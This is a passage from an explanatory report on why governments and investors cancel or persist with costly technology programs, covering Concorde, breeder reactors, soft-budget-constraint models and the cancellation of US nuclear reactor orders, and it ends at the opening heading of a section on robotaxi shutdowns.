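Concorde's termination cost was high because Britain had a treaty partner. None of the three American programs had one, so the United States could cancel them without negotiating with another government or risking a lawsuit from it. Lacking a partner doesn't guarantee that a government will stop, though. Japan had none at Monju and kept the reactor for 21 years after its first accident. Partners can also protect good projects. CERN belongs to a group of member countries, whose council usually decides by consensus.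 Riordan thinks this helped the Large Hadron Collider survive a large cost overrun in 2001, whereas the Super Collider had to win a vote in Congress every year.

An alternative already in use made it easier to give up the nuclear aircraft, and to a lesser extent the supersonic transport. But the programs that lasted had alternatives too, since airlines could buy subsonic jets instead of Concorde, and France was running ordinary reactors while it built Superphénix. Missiles probably mattered more than these alternatives because the Pentagon was paying for both the missiles and the nuclear aircraft. Its officials had to choose between the two within one defense budget, and would gain from ending the weaker one. The spending caps of the 1990s similarly gave members of Congress who wanted money for other projects a reason to end the Super Collider. In Britain, the ministers who spoke for Concorde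 in Cabinet were also responsible for the aircraft industry, so they had less to gain from cancelling the plane.

The evidence on whether jobs protect a program is mixed. The nuclear aircraft employed only about 7,000 people across at least five states, far fewer than Concorde employed in Britain alone. The supersonic transport was cancelled before it reached mass production. The space station's narrow survival suggests that spreading the work helps a program, but Clinch River was in a single state and survived for years because Howard Baker defended it in the Senate. Concentrated jobs seem to protect a program while its home state has a powerful enough defender, and the Super Collider lost one when Bush left office.

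New leaders found it easier to stop a program because they had not approved it themselves. Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft in his tenth week as president, after Eisenhower had cut it back but kept it going. But Britain changed its government three times while building Concorde, and each new government kept it. Carter was also new to office when he tried to stop the Clinch River reactor, but Congress had already granted the money. Kennedy acted before Congress had granted the next year's funds, and Congress let his decision stand. He also moved the remaining reactor research to the Atomic Energy Commission, as the aircraft's supporters on the Joint Committee had suggested that the commission run the program. Congress ended the supersonic transport against Nixon's wishes and the Super Collider against Clinton's, in both cases by refusing the money.

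## Why governments find it hard to end technology programs

Governments cancelled the nuclear aircraft, the supersonic transport and the Super Collider, but they kept Concorde and the breeder reactors going for years after the economic case for them had collapsed. Economists and political scientists have four main explanations for why programs last too long: the jobs a program creates, the funder's inability to refuse requests for more money, officials' concern for their reputations, and initial estimates that were too optimistic.

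### Jobs and contracts

A technology program brings large benefits to a few people and spreads its cost over everyone else. For example, a program that costs $330 million a year costs each American about $1, but it might pay the wages of 2,000 people in one congressional district. Those workers, their employer and their representative will fight hard to keep it, while few taxpayers will campaign against it over $1 a year.

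*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines how such pressures affected six American programs: the supersonic transport, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, solar cells, and synthetic fuels from coal. "Pork barrel" is American slang for public spending that legislators steer to their own districts.

Of the six, only the satellites clearly repaid their cost. But Linda Cohen told the journalist Anne Michaud that she did not consider a program a failure just because it made no money. Governments pay for research partly to find out whether something will work, and a negative answer is useful if officials act on it. She considered the solar cells a technical success, although the industry was still small in 1991. She called the other four programs failures because officials did not change them when evidence of problems emerged.

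Clinch River was one of the four. Cohen thought that the reasons for building the plant had disappeared by 1975 and that the government should then have returned to small-scale research. Instead, the government spent another eight years trying to build it. The site was in Tennessee, Howard Baker's state, but subcontractors all over the country worked on the project, so other members of Congress also had jobs to protect.

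Technology programs become politically harder to cancel over time. The American Prospect, a political magazine, reports Cohen and Noll's finding that arguments about costs and benefits carry the most weight when Congress first debates a program. Pressure to protect jobs is strongest once work has begun, because cancellation would then eliminate existing jobs. But nobody knows at the first debate whether the technology will work, and by the time Congress finds out, it is much less free to cancel the program.

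Local benefits do not always decide how members of Congress vote. Cohen and Noll found that these benefits had no effect on members whose districts gained little. Very large projects attracted so much attention that party and ideology mattered more than local benefits, so medium-sized projects were the most vulnerable to pork-barrel politics. The National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, largely avoid this problem and award large sums with little interference from Congress. Congress has also limited its own influence over military base closures by letting an independent commission choose the bases and allowing itself only to accept or reject the whole list.

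The same pressures can lead officials to choose the wrong technology. When nobody knows which design is best, it makes sense to fund several and drop the losers. But Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, argues that officials avoid this because they don't want to be blamed when a company loses. Two programs in the 1970s, on satellites and solar cells, did fund rival approaches. Both did well at first, but the government cancelled them too early, once some companies began to lose out. Cohen counted these two as the only successes among the six programs, and the government failed to correct the other four in time. Although six programs are too few to establish a general rule, they suggest that governments can stop projects but have trouble choosing the right ones to stop.

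### The soft budget constraint

Even a funder who cared only about money might keep paying for a bad project. The Hungarian economist János Kornai first described the soft budget constraint in 1976. Managers of state firms in socialist economies knew the government would cover their losses, so they had little reason to avoid them. In *The Soft Budget Constraint* (2014), Kornai objects to economists who apply the idea only to socialist firms.

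*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains why a rational funder may be unable to refuse further funding. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) gives a simpler version of the model, which is easiest to follow with numbers.

Suppose each project needs $1 billion a year. A fast project takes one year and is then worth $1.3 billion. A slow one takes two years and is then worth $1.6 billion after subtracting the cost of supervising it. Managers know which kind they have, but the funder finds out only after paying for the first year.

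| | Total spent | Value | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast project | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | +$0.3 billion |
| Slow project, stopped after one year | $1 billion | Nothing | −$1 billion |
| Slow project, finished | $2 billion | $1.6 billion | −$0.4 billion |

A funder who could recognize a slow project at the start would refuse it, because it would lose $0.4 billion overall. But after the first year, the funder has already spent $1 billion. Finishing costs another $1 billion and produces something worth $1.6 billion, so the funder continues. This decision is correct under the stopping rule and does not involve the sunk cost fallacy.

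The managers can predict that decision. In the model, they benefit from finishing a project, for example through a better reputation, but are worse off if it closes halfway. Those with slow projects would never ask for money if they believed the funder would stop, but they know it will continue, so they ask too. With seven fast projects and three slow ones, for example, the funder gains $2.1 billion on the fast projects and loses $1.2 billion on the slow ones, for a net gain of $0.9 billion. If managers believed a promise to abandon slow projects, the funder would keep the whole $2.1 billion. But they have no reason to believe it, since the funder would do better by breaking it.

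Dividing the money among several funders can make the threat believable. Suppose the first bank has only $1 billion, so a second bank must pay for the slow project's second year. The finished project is worth $4 billion with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The first bank can raise *p* by supervising the project more closely, which costs $2.5*p*² billion. A single funder who paid for everything would maximize 4*p* − 2.5*p*² by choosing *p* = 0.8. It would expect $3.2 billion from the project and spend $1.6 billion on supervision, leaving the $1.6 billion shown in the table.

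The second bank cannot see how well the first one supervises. If it expects *p* to be 0.8, it will ask for $1.25 billion if the project succeeds, because an 80 percent chance of $1.25 billion just covers its $1 billion loan. The first bank would then keep only $2.75 billion of the $4 billion, so it would supervise less, and *p* would fall to 0.55. If the second bank anticipates this, it will ask for $1.82 billion, but that would lower *p* to about 0.44. After a few more rounds of this reasoning, it would need more than the full $4 billion, so it refuses to lend, and managers with slow projects have no reason to apply.

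A national government is usually in the position of the single funder, because it can tax or borrow to pay for the second year. It may also continue projects that a bank would stop. A bank would not spend another $1 billion to finish a slow project worth only $0.7 billion, but a government that also counted $0.5 billion of benefits to the people running the project would value it at $1.2 billion and continue. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that a funder trying to maximize the benefit to society refinances bad projects even more readily than one seeking a profit.

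Maskin also describes a model by David Li in which a project continues if either the funder or the manager wants it to. Suppose finishing would lose the funder $0.2 billion but benefit the manager by $0.5 billion. The funder would have to pay the manager $0.5 billion to stop, so it loses less by finishing. Britain was in a similar position with Concorde if its lawyers were right that France could hold it to the treaty.

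In another model, by Ilya Segal, a sole supplier gains by staying inefficient. Suppose the firm could modernize and earn $100 million. If it doesn't, it will lose $50 million, but the government values its product enough to pay a subsidy of up to $400 million. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it ends up with $150 million after covering its loss, so it does not modernize. With several suppliers, a firm that stayed inefficient could not count on getting the subsidy.

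These models fit some of the cases better than others. The Clinch River utilities fixed their contribution early and left the government to cover almost every overrun, which is a soft budget constraint. But in the models by Dewatripont and Maskin, a profit-seeking funder continues because finishing has become worthwhile. By 1983 finishing Clinch River was not worthwhile, even if the money already spent was ignored, so jobs and Baker's influence explain its last years better. Maskin also acknowledges that the models assume funders cannot keep a promise to stop and do not explain why. A government with a reputation for cancelling bad projects might deter people from proposing them.

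### Reputations

Officials who started a project may continue it to avoid admitting a mistake. Arkes and Blumer's sunk-cost experiments showed that past spending sways people even in hypothetical decisions, and a minister also has a career at stake. This motive is hard to prove in a particular case because officials rarely write down that they are protecting themselves.

One indirect test of whether leaders keep programs alive to protect their reputations is whether new leaders cancel more. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) analyzed 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. An agency was about 67 percent more likely to be closed in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. Lewis attributes this to parties trying to destroy agencies they had opposed from the beginning, so it may have little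 to do with reputations.

A new administration of either party has fewer past decisions to defend, so it offers a better test of whether defending them keeps programs going. Lewis's estimates imply that closures were about 25 percent more likely under a new administration, after allowing for party, but the difference could be due to chance. Individual cases are also mixed. Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft program that Eisenhower had kept going, but Nixon fought for a supersonic transport that Kennedy, his former opponent, had started.

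Officials may also have good reasons to wait. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, point out that closing an agency is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. In their model, politicians learn about agencies from rare events, so an official who has seen few signs of failure may reasonably wait for more. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an official is waiting for better evidence or protecting a reputation.

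### Optimistic estimates

A project can win approval because its supporters underestimate the cost. Cohen told Michaud that researchers learn that small projects do not last long, so they propose very large ones, which are harder to cancel.

Projects can overrun even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose ten projects would each cost $2 billion and be worth $1.8 billion, so the government should reject them all. Engineers mistakenly estimate $1.6 billion for five of them and $2.4 billion for the other five. The government approves the five with low estimates, and every one of them goes 25 percent over its estimate. Once $1.6 billion has been spent on a project, finishing it is worthwhile, because another $0.4 billion buys something worth $1.8 billion.

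Costs rose steeply in most of the cases, but low estimates were not always the reason governments approved the programs. British ministers approved Concorde despite a warning that it made no economic sense, and errors in the original estimates explain only a small part of its later cost increase.

Demand forecasts were sometimes even less accurate, as the Atomic Energy Commission's were for nuclear power. Such an error can do more damage than a cost overrun, because a breeder reactor that nobody needs is a bad investment even if engineers build it on budget.

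### How often programs end

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study seemed to confirm that government agencies are nearly immortal. He compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to Lewis, only 27 of the 421 agencies in the study had been terminated. About 15 percent of the agencies on the 1923 list had disappeared by 1973.

Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 would be on neither list, so he could not count its closure. He also included only agencies inside the executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

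Lewis avoided the first problem by following every agency in his sample from its creation. Of the 426 agencies, 251, or 59 percent, had been terminated by the end of 1997. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to be terminated as those created by the executive branch. The risk of termination was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, since an agency then had fewer defenders with the power to save it.

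Closing an agency often does not end its work. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if many of its staff carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a new board to take over the remaining duties. The Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1975, but its successors continued the Clinch River reactor project for another eight years.

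Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) found in *After Enactment* that Congress commonly restructures and ends federal programs. They argue that it is most likely to do so when its party makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, the sample was all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, and program deaths spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

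The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that programs in the study had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially in each year of their first decade. At that rate, between 34 and 40 percent of programs would end or change substantially within ten years. Most of the 2,059 programs studied were not technology programs, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a reactor or aircraft project will last.

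Governments may be no worse than companies at ending programs. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organizations die and kept the 21 that met certain standards. She expected the highest death rates in the private sector but found them in the US federal government, with private companies second. The comparison is imperfect because reorganizing an agency can count as a death even when its work continues.

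Patashnik thinks people believe government programs never end because they notice the survivors, such as Social Security, and forget the dull programs that ended. Lewis makes the same point about old agencies. Few people now remember the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board.

Famous technology projects are a biased sample in the same way. Suppose a government starts 100 projects, drops 80 of them early and keeps 20 for too long. The 20 will cost the most and historians will write the most about them, so anyone who reads only those histories will conclude that governments never stop projects. France's ASTRID reactor, which the government shelved before construction, is much less well known than Superphénix. Concorde and the breeders are therefore good evidence of how governments end up continuing projects they should stop, but not of how often this happens.

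### When it is right to persist

Some programs deserve money that no investor would provide. Noll reports that between 25 and 75 percent of the total benefit of private research goes to competitors, customers and others outside the company that paid for it. The share is probably higher for basic science, which companies usually cannot patent. National defense is another example, because everyone in the country benefits whether or not they pay.

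These wider benefits can change whether a project should stop. Suppose finishing a research project would cost $1 billion, stopping would cost nothing, and the owner would gain $0.6 billion from the results. A private owner should stop. A government should continue if other people receive half of the total benefit, which would then be $1.2 billion, but should stop if they receive only a quarter, which would make the total $0.8 billion. The break-even share is 40 percent, well within Noll's range, so anyone who cites public knowledge as a reason to continue needs to estimate who will use the results and how much they will gain.

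Dewatripont and Maskin offer another defense of persistence. Suppose a slow project costs $1 billion in each of two years and is then worth $2.6 billion. Its profit of $0.6 billion is twice that of a fast project, but managers who doubt that anyone will pay for the second year will choose the fast one. Large, patient funders make the slower project possible. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this could help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long-term relationships with banks, seemed less focused on quick profits than American and British ones. A government that made itself unable to refinance any project would lose good slow projects as well as bad projects.

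Continuing a program is easiest to defend when it still produces knowledge or security that people will use, and no cheaper method would provide it. Monju failed this test because it was idle for most of its life. Superphénix had a stronger case, but France was learning more from the smaller Phénix at much lower cost. The nuclear aircraft was supposed to serve national security, but missiles could do the same job sooner.

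Continuing a large project can also damage the research that is supposed to justify it. Cohen said that as Clinch River's costs grew, the government cut its other breeder research to pay for the plant. NASA likewise took money from space science to cover overruns on the shuttle. Cohen recommended separating the budgets for science and technology development so that they would compete less directly. Long-term research also suffers when politicians lose interest in the problem it was meant to solve. Cohen said that funding for alternative energy fell sharply after oil prices dropped.

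## The cancellation of American reactor orders after 1974

By the end of 1982, American utilities had ordered 251 nuclear reactors and cancelled 100 of them. Neither the president nor Congress told them to stop. Private companies were building 88 of the cancelled reactors, and many cancelled them partly because they could no longer raise money on acceptable terms. In the same years, France and West Germany were building the breeder reactors Superphénix and Kalkar.

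### Orders and cancellations

The figures come from *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the Energy Information Administration, the Department of Energy's statistics agency. The study counts a reactor only if a utility had ordered it and its steam equipment, because a utility could announce a plant and apply for a permit at little cost.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
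|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| **Total** | **251** | **100** |

Utilities had spent about $10 billion on the 100 cancelled reactors, nearly 7 percent of their spending on power plant construction in those years. The early cancellations were cheap because before 1980 no utility cancelled a reactor it had begun to build. Nine of the 18 reactors cancelled in 1982 were under construction, and the most advanced was 27 percent complete.

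In 1984 TVA, the federal electricity company, abandoned four partly built reactors, two of them at Yellow Creek in Mississippi, which it expected to cost $10 billion, according to POWER Magazine. GAO reported that regulators had licensed 110 nuclear plants to operate by December 1988.

### How the money ran out

Utilities ordered most of these reactors when they expected demand for electricity to grow by at least 7 percent a year. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and demand grew more slowly. By 1981 the industry's regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts would need about 19,700 megawatts ten years later if demand grew by 7 percent a year, but only 13,400 if it grew by 3 percent. The difference is roughly the output of six large reactors.

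Construction was also becoming slower and more expensive, so utilities had to raise more of the money from outside investors. The Energy Information Administration's figures for private utilities show how their position worsened:

| | 1965 | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money needed from outside investors | $1.8 billion | $8.5 billion | $11.5 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Interest rate on new A-rated utility bonds | 4.7% | 9.2% | 10.3% | 13.4% |
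| Companies with bond ratings above Baa | 89% | 78% | 50% | 37% |
| Share price as a multiple of book value | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

High interest rates made long construction especially costly. A utility that borrows a dollar at 4.7 percent and repays it with interest after five years pays $1.26. At 13.4 percent for ten years, it pays $3.52.

Utilities usually could not charge customers for these costs until a plant was "used and useful", that is, producing electricity. Until then, they recorded as income the return they expected to collect later. This paper income grew from about 4 percent of private utilities' net income in 1965 to 41 percent in 1980.

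Lenders noticed that utilities' earnings had fallen from an average of 5.5 times the interest they owed to 2.6 times. Utilities' contracts with bondholders generally required earnings of at least twice the interest. Many large investors could not buy bonds rated Baa or lower.

Utilities could sell new shares, but this hurt the existing shareholders. Book value is a company's assets minus its debts, as recorded in its accounts. Suppose a utility has 10 million shares with a book value of $20 each, and earns 11.5 percent on book value, or $2.30 a share. If the shares sell for 0.7 times book value, or $14, the utility must sell another 10 million to raise $140 million. Even if it immediately earns 11.5 percent on the new money, its earnings fall to $1.96 a share.

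Managers therefore had good reason to build as little as possible. Cancelling a reactor stopped the spending and let the utility ask regulators for permission to recover its losses from customers. Reactors were riskier than coal plants because they took longer to build, cost 30 to 100 percent more and had less predictable costs. Utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants between 1972 and 1982.

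### Three Mile Island and the safety rules

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Utilities had already cancelled 52 of the 100 reactors before that year, and they had placed their last orders in 1978. According to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects in the second half of 1974 because their finances were worsening and forecasts of demand had fallen.

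The Three Mile Island accident made matters worse for the remaining reactors. Regulators issued no operating licenses for ten months and began requiring approved evacuation plans. But they had already been tightening safety rules for years as operating experience revealed new problems.

Utilities gave lower demand as a reason for about half of the 100 cancellations, financial constraints for 44 and changing regulation for 37. They gave financial constraints as the only reason for just five. Managers may have preferred to blame regulators or the economy rather than their own planning, but GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed falling demand growth, difficult financing and slow regulation among its five main causes.

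These causes cannot be fully separated. A new safety rule could delay a plant by a year, and the added interest weakened the utility's credit. The Energy Information Administration concluded that regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but could become one by adding to cost and delay.

It also thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have saved customers money by replacing plants that burned expensive oil and gas. If so, the shortage of capital ended some projects that were worth finishing. TVA, by contrast, could raise money easily but did not need the electricity, and it had no agreement to sell the surplus to neighboring utilities that were burning oil.

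### The Washington default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities in Washington State, began borrowing for reactors in 1971 and was building five by the mid-1970s. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells the region's hydroelectric power, backed the debt for the first three. Eighty-eight local utilities backed the debt for plants 4 and 5, promising to pay whether or not the plants ever produced electricity.

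Martorelli (2022) recounts in the magazine Financial History that many of those utilities were reluctant to sign. In June 1976 Bonneville's head, Donald Hodel, warned them that by mid-1983 Bonneville might not be able to supply all the power they needed. As energy secretary, Hodel later defended the Clinch River reactor.

By 1981 the estimated cost of the five plants had risen from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. The consortium could keep building only by selling more bonds, but investors would no longer buy enough of them. Voters also approved a measure requiring the consortium to get their consent before issuing bonds, though a federal appeals court struck it down. In January 1982 the consortium cancelled plants 4 and 5, on which it owed $2.25 billion.

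In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to promise the money, according to Financial History. The utilities refused to pay, and in July Chemical Bank demanded payment on behalf of the bondholders. The consortium could not pay, and The Christian Science Monitor called the default the largest in American history. The Securities and Exchange Commission investigated for years and released its staff's report, but took no enforcement action (SEC, 1988).

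The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* reports that bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar. Keeping the promise would have been ruinous for some of the utilities. OPALCO, a small island cooperative, estimated its share at $45 million over 30 years, which would have raised its members' bills by 60 percent, according to its *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*.

Bond investors stopped the project, but very late. They had relied on the utilities' promise to pay rather than on the plants' prospects, so for years they had little reason to ask whether the region needed the electricity. Public utilities elsewhere also spent heavily before giving up. Six publicly owned reactors accounted for $4.2 billion of the $10 billion that utilities lost up to 1982, an average of $700 million each. The other 94 averaged about $62 million, although many of those were only plans.

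Only plant 2 of the consortium's five plants ever operated, opening in 1984. Plant 1 was 60 percent built when the consortium halted work on it, having spent $2.1 billion, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration warned that a public utility that defaulted might find it disastrously hard to borrow again. The consortium returned to the bond market in 1989 and still supplies electricity under the name Energy Northwest.

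### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1966 and expected it to cost $75 million. It cost about $5.5 billion. After Three Mile Island, the company needed an approved evacuation plan, but the only roads off Long Island lead west through New York City. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county.

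The company finished the plant anyway and ran the reactor at low power for tests, but never operated it commercially. In 1989 it agreed to sell Shoreham to New York State for $1, and the state agreed to let the company raise its electricity prices. The state then dismantled the plant.

In *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, Ross and Staw (1993) used Shoreham to study escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Most earlier research had looked at individuals, often in experiments. Ross and Staw tested a theory that different forces keep a project going at different stages. At first, managers expect the project to be profitable. When bad news arrives, they want to justify their earlier decisions and avoid a public defeat. Later, the organization depends on the project because its finances, staff and plans are built around it.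 They concluded that Shoreham's history supported this theory. The company abandoned the plant only after negotiating a deal with the state that reduced its losses from stopping.

Shoreham is an extreme case, so it cannot show how often utilities behaved this way. De Bondt and Makhija (1988), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied the wider industry using prudence reviews, in which state regulators decide whether a utility spent its money sensibly and may charge customers for it. Burns, in *Prudent Investment Test*, counted 42 significant prudence cases between 1974 and 1983, compared with nine in the previous 30 years. De Bondt and Makhija found that regulators had often disallowed costs because of mismanagement that looked like the sunk cost fallacy.

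This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because regulators judged the utilities with hindsight and were under pressure to keep bills down. The rules on cost recovery also gave utilities a financial reason to finish bad plants. Suppose a utility has spent $3 billion on a reactor that needs another $1 billion and would then produce electricity worth $0.8 billion. Under the stopping rule, it should stop. But if it finishes, regulators may let it charge customers for the full $4 billion, which leaves $3 billion after the remaining $1 billion is paid. If it abandons the plant and recovers only half of what it has spent, it gets $1.5 billion. The money already spent is therefore not really a sunk cost for the utility, because it can recover more of that money by finishing.

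Uncertainty about costs can also justify continuing. Pindyck (1993), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, analyzed the decision to start or continue a nuclear plant in the 1980s. He distinguished uncertainty that only building can resolve from uncertainty about outside prices, such as wages. Suppose a plant would be worth $2 billion and is equally likely to need $1.2 billion or $3 billion more, and the first $0.3 billion of work will reveal which. The average cost of finishing is $2.1 billion, more than the plant would be worth. But a builder who can stop after the first $0.3 billion has an even chance of gaining $0.8 billion or losing $0.3 billion, an average gain of $0.25 billion. Uncertainty about wages or materials does not justify continuing in this way, because a builder can watch prices without spending anything. By the mid-1980s Shoreham's main problem was getting permission to operate,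 which further construction could not resolve.

### Who paid

State regulators divided the cost of an abandoned plant among the utility's investors, its customers and taxpayers. The Energy Information Administration examined 21 cancelled projects that had each lost more than $50 million. In 16 of them at least one regulator chose partial recovery, which usually let the utility collect its costs from customers over several years but earn no return on the amount still owed. The most common period was ten years. If investors could earn 13 percent a year elsewhere, $1 billion collected in ten equal yearly payments would be worth about $540 million as a lump sum at the start.

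Utilities could also deduct the loss from their taxable income in the year of cancellation, so taxpayers bore part of it. The agency estimated how a typical loss would be shared:

| Years over which customers pay | Investors | Customers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |

Investors paid less than half the cost in every case that the agency modeled, but they still expected to lose something. *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry* (2000) found that share prices fell when utilities announced that they were abandoning reactors, even though regulators had generally treated investors well.

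States differed greatly in how much of the cost of cancelled reactors they let utilities recover from customers. Ohio's supreme court and Oregon's regulator allowed no recovery at all. Only New York's regulator consistently allowed full recovery, including for Jamesport, a pair of reactors that the Long Island Lighting Company had planned. The company's investors therefore had reason to hope that customers would also pay for Shoreham, but in 1985 the regulator refused to let the company charge customers for about $1.4 billion of the plant's cost.

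The one advantage of full recovery is that the utility in the earlier example would gain nothing by finishing the reactor, since it could recover its whole $3 billion after abandoning it. But its investors would also have had little reason to worry about spending the first $3 billion. Investor exit cannot stop a failing project if customers must repay lenders and shareholders whatever happens. Guaranteed recovery gives a private utility a soft budget constraint, because its customers cannot refuse to cover its losses.

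### V.C. Summer

Several states later let utilities charge customers for a reactor while it was being built. Utilities argued that this reduced interest costs. Cooper, in *Public Risk Private Profit*, objected that it weakened consumer protection and distorted utilities' decisions. South Carolina's version was the Base Load Review Act, which *Developing Nuclear Energy with Advanced Cost Recovery* compares with similar laws in Georgia and Florida.

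Under that law, South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper began building two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in 2013. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and the utilities abandoned the project that July after spending about $9 billion. Customers of South Carolina Electric & Gas had already paid about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Feasibility period for Summer NPP*. Courts later convicted former executives of fraud. Santee Cooper passed its debt from the project on to its customers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *SC Nuclear Summit focuses on V.C. Summer* (2025).

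Georgia's utilities were building two reactors of the same design at the Vogtle plant when Westinghouse went bankrupt, but they chose to continue. They finished in 2024, after 15 years, at a cost of $36 billion, about $20 billion over budget. An opinion article, POWER Magazine's *Cost Makes Adding New Nuclear Power Plants Unthinkable*, criticizes Georgia's regulator for not protecting customers from the overruns. Both states let utilities charge customers for reactors before they were finished, so that policy alone does not determine whether a utility stops, though it left customers in both states with much of the risk.

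Private investors may now finish V.C. Summer. In December 2025 Santee Cooper agreed on terms with Brookfield, a Canadian investment company that co-owns Westinghouse. Brookfield plans to decide in early 2028 whether to complete the reactors. If it goes ahead, it would pay $2.7 billion, and Santee Cooper would keep about a quarter of the plant. Brookfield will need new licenses, because regulators cancelled the old ones in 2019 at the owners' request.

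The $9 billion already spent should not affect Brookfield's decision, but the half-built plant might, because it could reduce the cost of finishing. The Nuclear Company, which withdrew a rival bid, estimated that finishing would cost $20 billion to $30 billion (S&P Global, 2025). That is 56 to 83 percent of Vogtle's total cost, so the existing work may save less than the $9 billion spent on it. The Nuclear Company had complained that the bidding might have been unfair, but in 2026 it formed a joint venture with Brookfield to manage the work, according to World Nuclear News' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company target VC Summer project*.

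### New federal money

The federal government has taken on more of the risk. In 2025 it announced a partnership with Westinghouse's owners to build at least $80 billion worth of reactors. In June 2026 the Energy Department offered $17.5 billion in loans to start work on ten more AP1000 reactors (U.S. Department of Energy, *American Nuclear Supply Chain Loans*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that the loans would pay for parts that take years to make and that the first plants could open in the mid-2030s.

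Ordering the parts first lets the utilities stop before the most expensive work begins. The loans come to $1.75 billion per reactor, about a tenth of what each Vogtle reactor cost, so a utility that then cancelled would still avoid most of the expense. But manufacturers also made most of the parts for Clinch River before construction began, and supporters cited those parts as a reason to finish it. If the borrowers cannot repay the loans, taxpayers will bear the loss.

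The department is also lending for existing plants, which is less risky because they are already built. In September 2026 it lent NextEra Energy up to $1.9 billion to restart Duane Arnold, a closed reactor in Iowa (Proctor 2026, *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*). In October it offered Constellation Energy up to $5 billion to increase the output of eight plants by a total of 1.1 gigawatts (Patel 2026, *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*).

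### Did the retreat make people safer?

The cancellations reduced the number of reactors built, but they did not close the ones already running. At the end of 1974 the United States had about 30,000 megawatts of licensed nuclear capacity. Utilities then finished many of the plants already under construction, and by 1988 nuclear power supplied about 20 percent of the country's electricity. The number of people exposed to a possible accident therefore rose, though by less than it would have if utilities had built every reactor they had planned.

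Investors also chose which reactors to stop based on cost rather than danger. Once a reactor is finished, most of its construction money has been spent, so it is usually worth running even if it is close to a city. The reactor that melted at Three Mile Island was already finished and running. Safety and environmental objections did stop some plants. Six of the seven cancellations in 1972 were due to the site, either because opponents objected to the use of a lake or river for cooling or because regulators found the geology unsound or the population too dense. Evacuation was also the obstacle at Shoreham, which investors had been willing to finance to completion.

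The effect of a cancellation on public safety also depended on what replaced the reactor. The owners of Zimmer, a nearly finished reactor in Ohio, converted it into a coal plant. Coal smoke kills people even when a plant runs normally, so replacing a cancelled reactor with a coal plant could leave the public worse off. Where demand for electricity failed to appear, as happened at TVA, cancellation avoided the nuclear risk without adding pollution.

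## Robotaxi shutdowns: Uber ATG, Argo AI and Cruise

Between 2020 and 2024, three of the largest American developers of robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, lost the backing of their funders. Uber gave up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, and General Motors (GM) stopped funding Cruise. One of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian and one of Cruise's had dragged a pedestrian, but Argo had no comparable accident. Compared with the cancelled reactors, these cases are a better test of whether investors leave because a project is dangerous or only because it is expensive.

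### Uber's Advanced Technologies Group

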